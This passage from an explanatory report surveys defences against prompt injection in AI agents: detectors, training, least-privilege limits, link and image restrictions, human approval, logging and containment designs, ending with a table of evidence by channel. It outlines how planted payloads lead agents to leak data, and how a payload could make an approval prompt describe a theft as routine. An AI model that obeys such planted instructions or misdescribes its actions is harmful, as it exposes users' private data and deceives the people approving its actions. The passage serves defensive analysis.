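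Text classifiers are no use to an agent that works only from screenshots. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore tests text-based detectors only on agents that also receive a list of the page's elements.

Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a classifier the company offers for its CRM. The classifier scores the prompts that users submit, whereas a planted lead arrives in a customer record. Salesforce claims high accuracy but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. According to PromptArmor, the feature is still in beta, and Salesforce appears to train AI on customer data when a company turns the feature on.

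Dong and colleagues had found signs of planted instructions in models' activations, and they used these signs to build a defence. If a small classifier detects the signs before the model responds, the software starts the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this lowered the attacks' success rate from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B and from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B. A company that rents a commercial model can't read its activations, but the researchers found that a small open model reading the same conversation could detect the instructions about as well.

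Training can also teach a model to ignore instructions in emails and documents, and the system cards report low attack success rates for the latest models. This defence can also make an assistant less useful. If an employee forwards a message and asks the assistant to do what her colleague wants, it should follow the instructions in the email.

### Limiting what an obedient model can do

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the data and tools it needs for the task. David C recommends a strict version that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. In this version, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, while an assistant reads a stranger's email, it can't search the mailbox or send messages, because the stranger couldn't.

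Such a rule would have prevented most of the data thefts in the case reports, however well the attacker had worded the payload. But it would also prevent much of what people buy assistants for. If a customer proposed a meeting on Thursday, the assistant couldn't check the employee's calendar before drafting a reply. Developers can restore some of these uses by splitting the work, for example by having one agent extract the proposed date and ordinary software look it up in the calendar.

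Limits on outgoing links and images block the routes used in most of the demonstrated thefts. They also break images, remove links and create work for administrators. When Salesforce introduced its list of trusted addresses, TechNadu warned that companies had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Even with these limits, an agent can still send the data by email, as in PipeLeak.

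Requiring approval lets a person stop a model's action before it takes effect. The software has to hold back the whole action until the person answers, including any image or link preview that would contact an outside server. Notion's software failed to do this. The approval prompt should also show the real recipient and content, taken from the pending action itself. If the model writes the description, a payload can make it describe a theft as routine.

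If a support team sends 300 replies a day and takes 20 seconds to check and approve each one, approval takes 100 minutes a day. People who approve hundreds of harmless actions may also stop reading them. None of the studies of these attacks measured how often an employee would notice and refuse a harmful request, so the amount of protection approval gives in practice is unknown. Requiring approval only for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients would reduce the workload, but the software would need fixed rules for deciding which actions fall into those groups.

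David C also recommends logging the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine a payload, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. However, the logs create another large store of private text to protect.

### Can prompt injection be fixed?

David C stresses these limits because he doubts that detection, training and marking will ever rule out prompt injection the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after developers built databases into many websites without protecting them. The attacks became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better defaults.

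He concludes that companies should treat prompt injection as a permanent risk, distrust products that claim to stop it, and avoid using language models where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. He warns that otherwise there may be a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused.

Researchers who design systems to contain the attack mostly accept that a model can be fooled, but argue that the system around it can still offer some guarantees. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. In this design, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks whether the plan may send it to a given recipient. A payload can then corrupt the data but can't add a step to the plan.

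*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) makes the stronger claim that its method prevents injection "by design", however sophisticated the payload is. The software replaces the untrusted parts of a web page, such as advertisements and user comments, with labelled placeholders, so the agent never reads them. The guarantee holds only if the software identifies the untrusted parts correctly. Masking also doesn't help when the user wants to know what those parts say, for example when asking an assistant to summarise a stranger's email.

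Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to contain because they have to look at the page to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests a check that compares what the agent sees with the page's underlying code. This comparison works only if an attacker can't change both, so an attacker who controlled an advertisement could get past it by rewriting the code.

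These designs can give firm guarantees about particular actions, such as never sending customer data to an unknown address. This is consistent with David C's conclusion, since none of them makes the model itself reliable. Zhang and colleagues note that such systems can offer stronger protection than filters or training but take a lot of work to build. The designs also leave the problem of false summaries largely unsolved, because a model that reads a planted sentence can still repeat it to the user.

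### Evidence by channel

In the table, "measured" means researchers have published attack or detection rates. "Case reports" means researchers have examined the defence in a real product without giving a rate, and in most cases got past it. "Recommended" means experts advise the defence or vendors use it, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on that channel.

| Channel | Passing on only visible text | Stripping invisible characters | Marking, classifiers and training | Limits on tools, links and images | Approval |
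|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Recommended | Recommended | Measured | Case reports | Case reports |
| Document | Measured | Recommended | Measured | Case reports | Case reports |
| Record field | Little use in plain text | Recommended | Recommended | Case reports | Recommended |
| Code comment | Case reports | Recommended | Measured on coding agents in general | Case reports | Recommended |
| Transcript | No use against speech | No use against speech | Measured only for altered sound | Recommended | Recommended |
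| Collapsed block | Recommended | No use against ordinary folded text | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |
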